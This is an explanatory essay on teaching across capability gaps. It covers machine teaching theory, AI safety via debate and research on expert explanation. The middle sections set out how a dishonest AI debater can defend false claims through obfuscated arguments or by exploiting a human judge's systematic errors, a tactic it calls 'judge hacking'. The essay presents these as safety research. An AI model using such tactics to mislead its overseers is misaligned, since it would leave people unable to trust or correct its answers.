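This pattern fits the window. The rule for an immediate win saves no work, because anyone can look for a completed line. The rule for two moves is short and saves a lot of work. The rule for three moves also saves work, but its full form has seven clauses, and Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to people learning only part of it. A player who remembered only "make exactly one pair" might well make a pair that doesn't lead to a win. Participants also had to describe their strategies in writing, and nobody described the three-move rule well.

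The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Testing three kinds of position gives three chances of a striking result by luck, and a standard correction for this multiplies each p-value by three. The harm would still be significant at the usual 5% level (0.015), but the benefit would not (0.084). A second sample, of nine students with middling scores, was too small to settle the matter.

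Ai and colleagues also estimated the limit on size from what participants in the same study wrote about their strategies. Online participants rarely described more than two clauses' worth of the three-move rule, and students rarely more than four. The window therefore matches the results partly because both come from the same participants. A stricter test would measure each learner's limit beforehand and then predict which explanations would fail.

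### The teaching dimension

Computer scientists have studied a simpler kind of lesson, in which the teacher only shows examples and labels them "yes" or "no". In this theory, a concept is any rule that sorts items into those two groups, and the learner starts with a list of possible concepts. A set of labelled examples teaches a concept if it rules out every other concept on the list. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a list as the number of examples that a perfect teacher needs for its hardest concept:

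TD(C) = the maximum, over concepts c in C, of the size of the smallest set of examples that singles out c

The lesson has to work for every learner who rejects concepts that contradict the examples. Without this condition, the teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing on a code in which, say, showing item 12 means "the answer is concept 12".

Suppose that 1,000 parcels weigh 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000 grams, and that the post office charges extra for parcels at or above a certain weight. The learner knows all this except the weight at which the charge starts. There are 1,001 possible rules, including one under which no parcel costs extra. If the charge starts at 637 grams, the teacher shows that the 636-gram parcel does not cost extra and that the 637-gram parcel does. The first example rules out every lower starting point and the second rules out every higher one, so two examples are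 enough, as they would be with a million parcels.

Now suppose the post office chose arbitrarily which parcels cost extra, so that any subset of the 1,000 is possible. There are 2^1000 subsets, and each labelled parcel halves the number that remain possible. After 999 examples two subsets remain, one with the last parcel and one without it, so the teacher has to label all 1,000. That leaves no parcel on which the learner could show any improvement, so transfer is impossible.

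A good teacher's advantage is therefore large in one case and nonexistent in the other. Singla and Zhu (2017), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, use a threshold to compare teaching with learning from random examples and with learning by asking questions. For the parcels, the numbers of examples are:

| Source of the examples | Threshold at 637 grams | Arbitrary subset |
|---|---|---|
| Random parcels, without repeats | About 667 on average | 1,000 |
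| Parcels the learner chooses to ask about | At most 10 | 1,000 |
| Parcels a perfect teacher chooses | 2 | 1,000 |

The number of possible rules does not by itself explain the difference. Goldman and Kearns describe a list that contains "every item is a yes" and, for each item, "every item except this one is a yes". With 1,000 items, this list has 1,001 rules, as many as the list of thresholds. A teacher can convey any rule that has an exception by showing the exception. But to teach that every item is a yes, the teacher has to show all 1,000, because any item left out might be the exception. Removing that rule from the list lowers the teaching dimension from 1,000 to 1.

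This result is odd, because "they are all yes" is the easiest of these rules to put into words. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) points out that judging a list by its hardest concept is often too restrictive, and discusses an alternative, the recursive teaching dimension. This involves setting aside the concepts that are easiest to teach, then the easiest of those left, and so on. A learner who knows that the teacher works this way can infer that the teacher would have shown an exception if there were one. On this measure, the same list needs only one example.

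### Teachers who do not know their learners

The main objection to the theory is that real teachers rarely know which concepts a learner is considering. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this can matter. In one version of its construction, there are 1,000 objects with 500 measurements each. The measurements are all positive for half of the objects and all negative for the other half. The teacher wants to convey which objects belong to which half, and the learner tries to find the boundary between them on a single measurement. A teacher who knows which measurement the learner uses can show the two objects closest to zero on it, one on either side. But each measurement has a different closest pair, so a teacher who does not know has to show all 500 pairs, because the learner may misjudge any pair left out.

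Human teachers seem to allow for such uncertainty. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which everyday objects a person can pick up with one hand. They first arranged pictures of the objects from least to most graspable, so the task resembled the parcel problem. None began with objects near the boundary. Twenty began with the most graspable object and six with the least, and on average they used about eight examples. The robot was not learning, so the study shows how people choose to teach but not how well their lessons work.

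Khan and colleagues explain why starting with extreme cases can be sensible. Suppose that the relevant feature runs from 0 to 1 with the boundary at ½, and that the teacher shows a positive example at a and a negative one at b. The learner may also be paying attention to irrelevant features, on which the two examples differ by a total of c. If the learner picks at random among all the rules that fit both examples, the expected error on new cases is

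((½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c) / (2(a − b + c))

If there are no irrelevant features, c is zero, and examples just either side of the boundary bring the error close to zero, while the extremes, a = 1 and b = 0, leave it at 25%. With one irrelevant feature on which the examples differ by ⅓, the extremes leave an error of about 31%. The boundary examples leave 50%, which is no better than guessing, because nearly all the rules that fit them concern the irrelevant feature. So the examples that work best for a learner the teacher knows well can be useless for one the teacher doesn't know.

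One reply to the objection is that teachers can find out what their learners think. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher can teach without knowing the learner's list by repeatedly quizzing the learner and choosing new examples from the mistakes. For 1,000 items, 1,001 possible concepts and an ideal lesson of two examples, a method with a 95% probability of success needs at most about 227 examples on average, far more than two but far fewer than 1,000. It may also take some 22,000 quiz questions, and Dasgupta and colleagues accept that it suits machines better than people.

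Quizzing a whole class is harder than quizzing one learner. Zhu, Liu and Lopes prove in *No Learner Left Behind* that when a teacher has to give every learner the same examples, the number needed grows with the diversity of the class.

Teachers can also use words. Telling a learner to "go by the weight" eliminates every rule about size or colour at once, but the teaching dimension counts only examples. Khan and colleagues let 16 participants speak freely to the robot and limited the other 15 to the words "graspable" and "not graspable". Three of the free speakers showed only graspable objects and explained why each one was graspable. No other participant used only positive examples.

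### Learners who lack the right concepts

The theory also assumes that the right concept is on the learner's list. Suppose the post office charges extra only for parcels between 400 and 600 grams, and the learner can imagine only a single threshold. Correctly labelled parcels of 300, 500 and 700 grams contradict every rule the learner has. Further examples will not help until the learner thinks of a rule with two boundaries. If McGinn is right about consciousness, people can never form the concepts needed to explain it.

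In ordinary cases, a teacher can supply the missing concept first. Ai and colleagues taught everyone what a pair was before explaining how to win, and suggested breaking long strategies into a series of short lessons. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) extends the cognitive window to lessons taught in sequence. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations given this way have helped people rediscover merge sort, which sorts a list by splitting it, sorting the parts and merging them.

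New concepts can also help people learn things that the teacher never tells them. Davies and Sankar (2026), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, consider a farmer who wants to know how well two fertilisers work but can run only one trial. The farmer learns little from the trial without knowing how the fertilisers are related, but a farmer who knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen can apply them together, measure the effect of nitrogen and draw conclusions about both.

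The benefit depends on how much the fertilisers have in common. Suppose the farmer is equally unsure about each, and the random variation in a trial has the same variance as that uncertainty. In Davies and Sankar's model, the best single trial removes 25% of the uncertainty for a farmer who does not know about nitrogen. For a farmer who does know about it, the best trial removes about 58% if the two effects have a correlation of 0.8. If the effects are unrelated, the concept does not help, just as no concept can shorten the list of arbitrary parcels. It also does not help if the farmer can run unlimited trials. In a field experiment in Uganda that Davies and Sankar cite, farmers who received both concepts and data made more profitable decisions than farmers who received only data.

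### Whether the size of the gap still matters

Teaching concepts one at a time answers part of the objection, but the size of the gap between teacher and learner still matters. A learner who is further behind is likely to lack more of the concepts that a short explanation relies on, and each takes time to teach. The rule about pairs can be explained in one sentence to somebody who knows what a pair is, but somebody who has never played a board game would need a short course to understand it. The form of the knowledge and the size of the gap are therefore not fully independent, because whether a rule is short depends on the learner.

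Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest set of examples is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, which is very hard to solve exactly for large cases. A stronger teacher could therefore also have an advantage in finding better lessons, or in inventing a concept as useful as the pair where weaker teachers saw only a long list of cases.

The experiments with Metagol and the Island Game cannot show how widely this view holds. The programs found rules for a disguised family relation and a children's game, and they were much less capable in general than the people they taught. Schut and colleagues applied a similar idea to a much stronger teacher, the chess program AlphaZero, keeping only those of its concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples.

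## The view that a weaker party can judge what it could not work out

Teaching may be unnecessary if the weaker party only needs to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who can't cut a key can still test a locksmith's copy by trying it in the door. On this view, people could use and supervise a far more capable reasoner without acquiring its abilities, as long as they had a reliable way to judge its answers.

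### Answers that come with a certificate

A certificate is extra information that lets someone check an answer with much less work than finding it took. For example, 8,051 is not prime. Someone dividing it by each prime in turn would try 22 primes without success before reaching 83, but someone given the factors 83 and 97 can check the answer with one multiplication.

The difference in difficulty between factoring and multiplying grows quickly with the size of the number. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge, is the product of two primes. A laptop can multiply two proposed factors almost instantly, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. Multiplying checks the factors equally well whether they come from a superintelligent machine or a known liar, so the size of the capability gap does not matter.

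A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists treat this as a rough definition of "feasible". P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.

Many useful answers come with no obvious proof that can be easily checked. If a travel agent says that Alaska is the best place for your holiday, no single fact confirms it, because the claim compares Alaska with every other destination. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to judge such answers.

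### How debate works

In their proposal, two equally strong AI systems, Alice and Bob, each give an answer to a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them made the most useful true statements. One wins only if the other loses. The systems are trained on these verdicts and could later answer questions without a debate.

In the holiday example, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins, even though the judge has not compared every destination or heard everything relevant to these two. A capable opponent would have mentioned any better destination or stronger objection, so one well-chosen line of argument is evidence about all the others.

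The argument depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as a hypothesis to test in each setting, and researchers have since run many experiments with human and AI judges.

### What a judge could decide under perfect play

Irving and colleagues also analysed an idealised version of the game, in which the judge is a polynomial-time program that makes no mistakes and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The more statements the debaters can make, the harder the questions this judge can settle:

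| Statements | When the answer is "yes" | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge works out that it is | P |
| One | Alice has a statement that the judge can confirm | NP |
| Two | Alice has a statement that survives every reply by Bob | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | Alice has a good next statement whatever Bob says, until the end | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go that limits the number of moves. A program could try every line of play in turn, which would take a very long time but little memory, because it would keep track of only one line at a time.

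The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE question can take the form in the last row of the table. If the answer is "yes", Alice always has a winning statement available, and if it is "no", Bob does. In Go, the debaters play the game, and a novice who could not choose a good move can still check that the moves are legal and count the score.

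### A dispute about 1,024 numbers

Suppose a company has 1,024 receipts and Alice says they add up to £60,000. The true total is £59,900. The judge has no time to add up the receipts, but Bob does, and he says Alice is wrong.

Alice now has to state the total for each half of the pile. She says £30,100 for the first 512 receipts and £29,900 for the rest, and the judge checks that these add up to £60,000. Since the overall total is wrong, at least one of the two half totals must be wrong. Bob knows that the first half comes to £30,000, so he challenges that one. Alice then has to split it into two groups of 256, and Bob again picks a group whose total is wrong.

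The disputed pile halves each round, so ten rounds reduce it from 1,024 receipts to one. Alice has now committed to a claim about that receipt, say that it is for £140. The judge looks at it, sees £40 and rules for Bob. The judge has done ten additions and read one receipt. A pile of about a million would take only twenty rounds. If Alice had told the truth from the start, every receipt would have matched her claims and Bob could not have won.

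Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below a very large number, with a judge who tests only one number at the end. The method also works for a long computer simulation. Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step. But the method requires a simulation without randomness, because Alice could otherwise choose random outcomes that make every step look plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely.

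### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob wins the dispute about the receipts because he can work out which half is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments where debaters can't do this. In tests where people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

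Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has some. Alice nevertheless claims that it has none. She picks a number X and says that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false. But if he could reliably tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and nobody knows how to find one efficiently.

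Barnes and Christiano also give a method in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is equally likely to be true or false. She then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false (the first if A is false, the second if A is true), and neither debater knows which. Alice can split each assertion again in a similar way, so that after ten rounds her argument rests on 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false. If Bob has to guess at each round, his chance of finding the false one is 1 in 1,024.

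The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because some correct ones are just as long. A dishonest Bob can say that a correct argument must contain a flaw he can't locate, which is what an honest Bob says about an obfuscated one. In both cases, almost any step the judge checks will be right. Barnes and Christiano do not think RSA-2048 itself would fool a careful judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They found no similar warning sign in the physics arguments.

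An obvious remedy is to make both debaters write out their whole argument in advance, in steps the judge can follow, but this works only if the argument is short enough to write. An AI system may reach its answer quickly by using concepts the judge lacks, and an argument that avoids those concepts may be too long for even the system to write. Barnes and Christiano think human experts are in a similar position. Experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to give an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step, partly because their confidence rests on experience.

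Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power cannot achieve the theorem's result. If the debaters run in polynomial time, they argue, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is NP except that the checker may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. Debate could then settle little more than certificates can.

### Letting the challenger be uncertain

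*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses one of Bob's estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that smaller claim, and the judge settles the last one. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more if the error was large.

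Suppose that Alice splits a false claim into ten steps, one of which is false, and that neither debater knows which. Bob says that the overall claim is false and that each step has a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent, because he believes that exactly one of the ten is wrong. If Alice picks a step at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time. Her average gain is

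0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If all ten steps are true and Alice knows it, Bob cannot safely use the same estimates. Whichever step she picks, the judge confirms it and she gains 0.1. Under these rules, Alice therefore gains from knowing that her steps are true, and she earns nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice in the full game can guarantee a positive average score against any Bob if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its steps do not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. They also prove that some Bob in this game, using only moderately more computing power, can keep a dishonest Alice's average score close to what her correct answers alone would earn, even if her argument is unstable.

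They measure stability with a number ρ. If each step has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is whatever most of the studies find. Overturning it would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance, even if the errors tend to occur together. By contrast, an argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, and one that needs all of its thousand steps has a ρ of 1,000.

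An honest Alice's guaranteed score is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. The score therefore shrinks quickly in deep or fragile arguments. The number of debates needed to produce a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

The reply to Barnes and Christiano is therefore only partial. Many mathematical proofs depend on every step, and an honest Alice who has only an unstable argument will lose on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical claims to a computer proof checker and using debate for the rest. The guarantees also apply only to average scores, so a judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. Chen, Li and Xun, who co-wrote the paper, found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

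The guarantee about Bob's computing power also needs qualification. The bound on his size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using correct answers that would take exponential computation to find. Experiments would be needed to show whether ordinary training would produce such a Bob.

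### Judges who make systematic mistakes

All these results assume that the judge's own answers are correct, or at least not wrong in ways that a debater can exploit. In the dispute about receipts, suppose that the judge tends to misread a handwritten 7 as a 1. Alice can make her whole lie depend on one receipt with a 7 on it, and the debate will end with the judge reading that receipt. A judge who reads 99% of receipts correctly could therefore be wrong in every debate.

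Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Under his proposed rule, Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that size. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of errors. With 10,000 equally common questions and an ε of 1%, Bob may overwrite 100 answers. Even if Alice is right, she will lose if her case depends on a single answer, because Bob can overwrite it, but she can win if she has enough separate lines of support.

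The 1% error rate may hold only for the questions people normally meet. Trained debaters may lead them to strange questions, nearly all of which they would get wrong. The researcher Wei Dai raised another objection in the comments on Irving's proposal. If the dispute is about whether one particular computer program will ever stop, the questions that bear on it are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Bob could overwrite all of them, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her answer without the judge's help.

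Using several judges might help. In a 2026 theoretical paper, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call the exploitation of a judge's errors "judge hacking" and argue that diverse juries could reduce it (discussed in Carro, Mester and colleagues, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and adding more judges who make those errors doesn't help.

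Shared errors are most likely where nobody has clear standards for a good answer. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research includes many such tasks, and that human judgment on them is systematically flawed. They warn that AI systems could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments without intending to deceive. A post with the same title adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence. For example, ten studies that rely on one faulty dataset deserve much less weight than ten independent ones.

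### What a correct verdict leaves the judge with

Even when debate works perfectly, the judge may learn almost nothing. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that a "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, but they disagree about whether the free functor is unique. The judge can infer that the free functor is unique, because it is the only left adjoint of the only forgetful functor, and can rule correctly without knowing what any of these terms mean.

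A judge who recognizes the right answer in a debate does not thereby learn to solve similar problems. The judge could not use the free functor to solve another problem, or spot a mistake in the next proof without two more debaters. Similarly, checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 does not make someone better at finding the factors of 8,023, and the judge who ruled on the receipts still cannot tell whether next month's total is right. The format even discourages teaching, because the debaters follow one line of argument and leave out everything else that is relevant.

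Sometimes people need only a correct verdict. A bank that wants to know whether a set of accounts is accurate does not need to get better at accounting. But a judge who has learned nothing depends on the debaters for every new question, and may not know enough about the subject to think of the most important ones.

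## Why experts explain badly to novices, and what helps

Experts know the most about a subject, but they can be hard to learn from. One possible reason is that knowing a subject well makes people worse at explaining it. If so, even a willing and far more capable teacher might be of little use to a beginner. But if experts explain badly only because they use poor methods, better methods should help however far ahead they are. Experiments on human experts and novices give some support to both explanations.

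### Misjudging what other people know

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a psychologist at Stanford University, asked people to tap the rhythm of a familiar tune, such as "Happy Birthday", while a listener tried to name it. As the writer Ian Leslie recounts, the tappers predicted that listeners would name 50% of the tunes, but the listeners named only 3 of 120, or 2.5%.

Economists have modelled this curse of knowledge as a weighted average. When you predict how well someone without your knowledge will do,

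prediction = w × (success rate with your knowledge) + (1 − w) × (success rate without it)

The value of w ranges from 0, if you set your own knowledge aside completely, to 1, if you assume that everyone knows what you know. Someone who already knows the tune will "recognise" it 100% of the time, so Newton's figures give 50 = 100w + 2.5(1 − w), and w is about 0.49. This means the tappers moved only about halfway from their own point of view to the listeners'.

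The tappers were no more musical than the listeners and had only the advantage of knowing the tune, so people can suffer from the curse of knowledge without being experts. This can happen even when the listener has no chance of understanding. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes an experiment in which Mandarin speakers overestimated how well Americans understood what they said in Chinese, even after the researchers had told them that the Americans knew no Chinese. The Americans also overestimated how much they had understood.

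In 1999, Pamela Hinds asked people how long a beginner would need to learn basic tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. This suggests that expertise itself makes people worse at these estimates, although people who become expert with a gadget may be the ones who found it easy from the start.

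### Four experiments on trivia questions

An experimenter can avoid that problem by teaching people during the experiment. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, asked 131 students 40 trivia questions. After answering each question, the students saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. They went through the list three times. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the same questions and got 44% right on average.

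| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the students answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Their average estimate for other students | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Correlation between their estimates and the true figures | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

From the start, the students overestimated what others knew, and they did so slightly more as they learned. They also became slightly worse at telling hard questions from easy ones, as the falling correlation shows. A teacher who overestimates a class equally on every topic can slow down, but one who doesn't know which topics are hard will spend time on the wrong ones.

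In a second experiment, students saw the correct answers to only half of the questions. Their overestimates grew only for that half, which is good evidence that seeing the answers caused the increase. But seeing the answers also helped students tell hard questions from easy ones, probably because an obscure answer is a sign of a hard question.

Tullis and Feder think self-centredness, the inability to set aside what one knows, is not the main reason people misjudge which questions are hard, although it is the usual explanation for the curse of knowledge. In their third experiment, students estimated what others knew without first answering the questions themselves, and their estimates no longer got worse from round to round. In the fourth, 352 students studied some of the answers up to three times and others not at all. About half then answered each question just before estimating, which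 drew attention to their own knowledge, and the rest made all their estimates before answering any questions.

People who answered the questions before estimating what others knew relied more on their own experience, such as whether they knew the answer and how quickly it came to mind. In a statistical model of the estimates, this experience had a weight of 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the others. But the two groups were about equally good at telling hard questions from easy ones, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.47. Tullis and Feder conclude that people mainly lack good clues about what others know, so they have nothing better to use when they rely less on their own experience.

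This conclusion may go too far. Judging by the true figures, the students should have given their own experience a weight of only about 0.35, so even those who estimated first relied on it too much. The experiment removed little more than a third of this excess reliance, and a stronger intervention might have improved their judgments. Tullis and Feder also accept that their data cannot establish why people overestimate how much others know in total. Their students could easily remember learning the answers a few minutes earlier, whereas experts may have forgotten learning things that now seem obvious. Tullis and Feder therefore expect experts' estimates to be more biased.

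### Finding out what a pupil thinks

The results of attempts to correct these misjudgments fit the idea of missing clues fairly well. In earlier experiments that Tullis and Feder review, people made the same errors even when they were warned about the curse of knowledge, told to take the other person's point of view, or rewarded for accurate predictions. Their predictions improved when they had information about the particular people concerned.

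The writer Annie Murphy Paul reports that programmers who recalled their own experiences as learners estimated more accurately how long a novice would need to write a program. She also reports that experts judge beginners' difficulties more realistically after listing the hurdles beginners face. Designers of online courses can use records of where students get stuck instead of guessing what is easy.

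Tullis and Feder cite evidence that school teachers consistently overestimate what their pupils know, across many ages and subjects, even though teachers have far more information about their pupils than Newton's tappers had about their listeners. Teachers' accuracy depends partly on how well they know the pupils and whether they give short tests as they teach.

A teacher may correctly predict that 40% of a class will get a question wrong without knowing what those pupils misunderstand. One pupil may think that 0.35 is larger than 0.8 because 35 is larger than 8, while another may have misread the question. A follow-up question such as "Which is larger, 0.4 or 0.12?" would distinguish between them. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that asking such questions can work in theory.

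### When abstract explanations help

Experts may also choose the wrong things to say. In *Bothered by Abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) asked experts and beginners to explain how to wire an electronic circuit, which the beginners had only just learned to do. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners, and fewer concrete ones.

Novices then tried to wire the circuit using instructions from either experts or beginners. Those who had learned from beginners did better and reported fewer problems with the instructions. But when novices tried a different wiring task, those who had learned from experts did better. *Expertise* (2022), a blog post by zenlex, adds that when novices repeated the original task, those who had learned from experts improved more than the others.

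A factory that needs the same circuit wired a hundred times might therefore ask a beginner to write the instructions, while a college that wants students to wire circuits they have never seen should ask an expert. If the aim is transfer, this experiment supports using experts, although it is often cited as evidence against them. It also shows that testing students only on the task they practised can make the better lesson look worse.

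Hinds and colleagues think the abstract concepts helped novices apply what they had learned on one task to the other. This is plausible, since a rule about how current flows applies to more circuits than an instruction like "put the red wire in the third hole". However, experts' instructions probably differ from beginners' in other ways. A more direct test would give one group of novices both an expert's principles and a beginner's concrete steps. If that group did best on both tasks, experts could avoid the disadvantage by adding concrete steps.

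### Whether the best performers give the best advice

*Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) compared advice from people of different abilities in studies with 8,693 adults. Most of the studies used Word Scramble, a game in which players have 60 seconds to find as many words as possible on a board of letters. More than 1,100 players said whose advice they would like, and they strongly preferred the best performers.

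The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* describes how the researchers tested whether this preference was sensible. They asked 100 people to play six rounds and write advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played one round, and some of them then read the advice of a randomly chosen adviser before playing five more. Their scores improved, but the best performers' advice helped no more than anyone else's. A study with darts had similar results.

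The people who received the advice mistakenly believed that the best performers' advice had helped them more, although they knew nothing about who had written it. Two research assistants who did not know the purpose of the study rated the advice on seven properties, including how clear, authoritative and practical it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, and it did not correlate with how much they improved. Learners who choose a teacher by how much they feel they have learned may therefore choose badly.

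These studies give little reason to think that strong performers are worse advisers, since their advice was on average as good as other people's. But the advisers were ordinary players who had played for only a few minutes, and a high score in a word game may depend mostly on vocabulary, which nobody can teach in a paragraph. Experts might be able to show more of what they know when advising on surgery or chess, and Levari and colleagues limit their conclusion to "at least some domains".

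Levari and colleagues suggest several reasons why the best performers' advice was no better. Some may perform well without communicating well, and a long list of suggestions may be more than anyone can use. Top performers may also leave out the basics. Someone who has played baseball every day since childhood may not think to tell a beginner how to grip the bat.

### The steps that experts leave out

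If a surgeon leaves something out when describing a procedure, a trainee who follows the description may harm a patient. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe a complex procedure. When surgeons described it from memory, they unintentionally left out almost 70% of what a novice would need to know. Paul quotes a similar estimate from Ken Koedinger, who studies learning at Carnegie Mellon University, that experts in general can put only about 30% of what they know into words.

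To count omissions, researchers need a list of everything the expert should have said. In one study, researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the neck. They compared transcripts of the lessons with a master list they had compiled from detailed interviews with three other surgeons.

The percentage depends heavily on what the list includes. If one surgeon mentions a precaution that others consider unnecessary, they appear to have forgotten it. Splitting "make the incision" into five smaller steps also produces more omissions than counting it as one. The 70% figure is therefore a rough estimate, and it is weak evidence of how much worse a trainee would perform. But it is too large to dismiss as a matter of counting, and it fits what Michie and Hayes-Michie observed when experts tried to state their own rules.

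The usual explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic, so experts no longer notice what they do. In *The art of chicken sexing*, for example, Horsey (2002) points out that most fluent readers feel they recognise whole words at a glance, and that some schools have taught reading on this basis. Yet when people had to decide quickly whether a word named a flower, they often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". This suggests that they were turning letters into sounds without noticing. Research reviews also find that children learn to read much better when teachers explain how letters correspond to sounds. Adults who relied on their own impression of how they read would therefore choose the less effective method.

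Horsey also describes Britain in 1940, when the threat of invasion created an urgent need for people who could identify aircraft. Some enthusiasts could already do it very well, but they did not know how they had learned or how to teach others. The training centres had to develop their methods partly by trial and error.

### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for drawing out what experts know but don't mention. Global Cognition, a research company, reports more than 100 variants. Most go through the same broad stages.

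An analyst first reads manuals and case reports, watches recordings and talks informally to people who do the job. This gives the analyst a rough idea of the kinds of knowledge involved, such as a sequence of actions, a set of decisions or an ability to notice warning signs. The analyst then observes experts at work and interviews them, usually about particular cases and decisions. Next, the analyst compares the experts' accounts, looks for gaps and disagreements, and goes back to the experts to resolve them. Finally, the analyst turns the result into a lesson, a checklist or a set of exercises.

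Suppose a hospital wants new nurses to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before it becomes obvious. An experienced nurse asked how she does it may say only that some patients "look wrong". An interviewer can take her through one case from the start of the shift, asking what first caught her attention, what else might have explained it, and what a new nurse would have missed. She may then remember that the patient was breathing slightly faster than an hour earlier and had stopped answering questions in full sentences. A trainer can teach new nurses to look for both signs. Laura Militello (2026), who helped develop a simplified version of cognitive task analysis for people without a background in psychology, describes a project that used cognitive task analysis to design training in recognising sepsis.

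A meta-analysis compared teaching based on cognitive task analysis with teaching whose content was chosen in other ways. The average benefit was large, 0.87 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average learner taught from such an analysis would outperform about 81% of the other learners. The benefit varied considerably with the type of analysis and the setting, and few controlled studies were available.

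Part of the benefit may also come from the care that goes into such lessons. Someone who has spent weeks interviewing experts is likely to write clearer material than an expert with an afternoon to prepare. This matters for whether expertise blocks teaching, because a lesson that improves only through better writing does not prove that the expert had hidden knowledge. The reason for the improvement hardly matters to a hospital deciding how to train its staff.

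*Cognitive task analysis*, a page by the research centre LearnLab, cites evidence that even skilled performers can improve by learning from a model of how an expert thinks. So the method may help more than just beginners.

### Teaching people to sex chicks in a minute

Sexing day-old chicks is a standard example of what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Egg producers want to remove the males before spending money on feed, but visible differences such as the comb appear only after about a month. Professional sexers open the chick's vent, glance for about half a second at the bead, a structure the size of a pinhead, and decide. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. Many say they often have no idea how they do it, and Horsey quotes one who said, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

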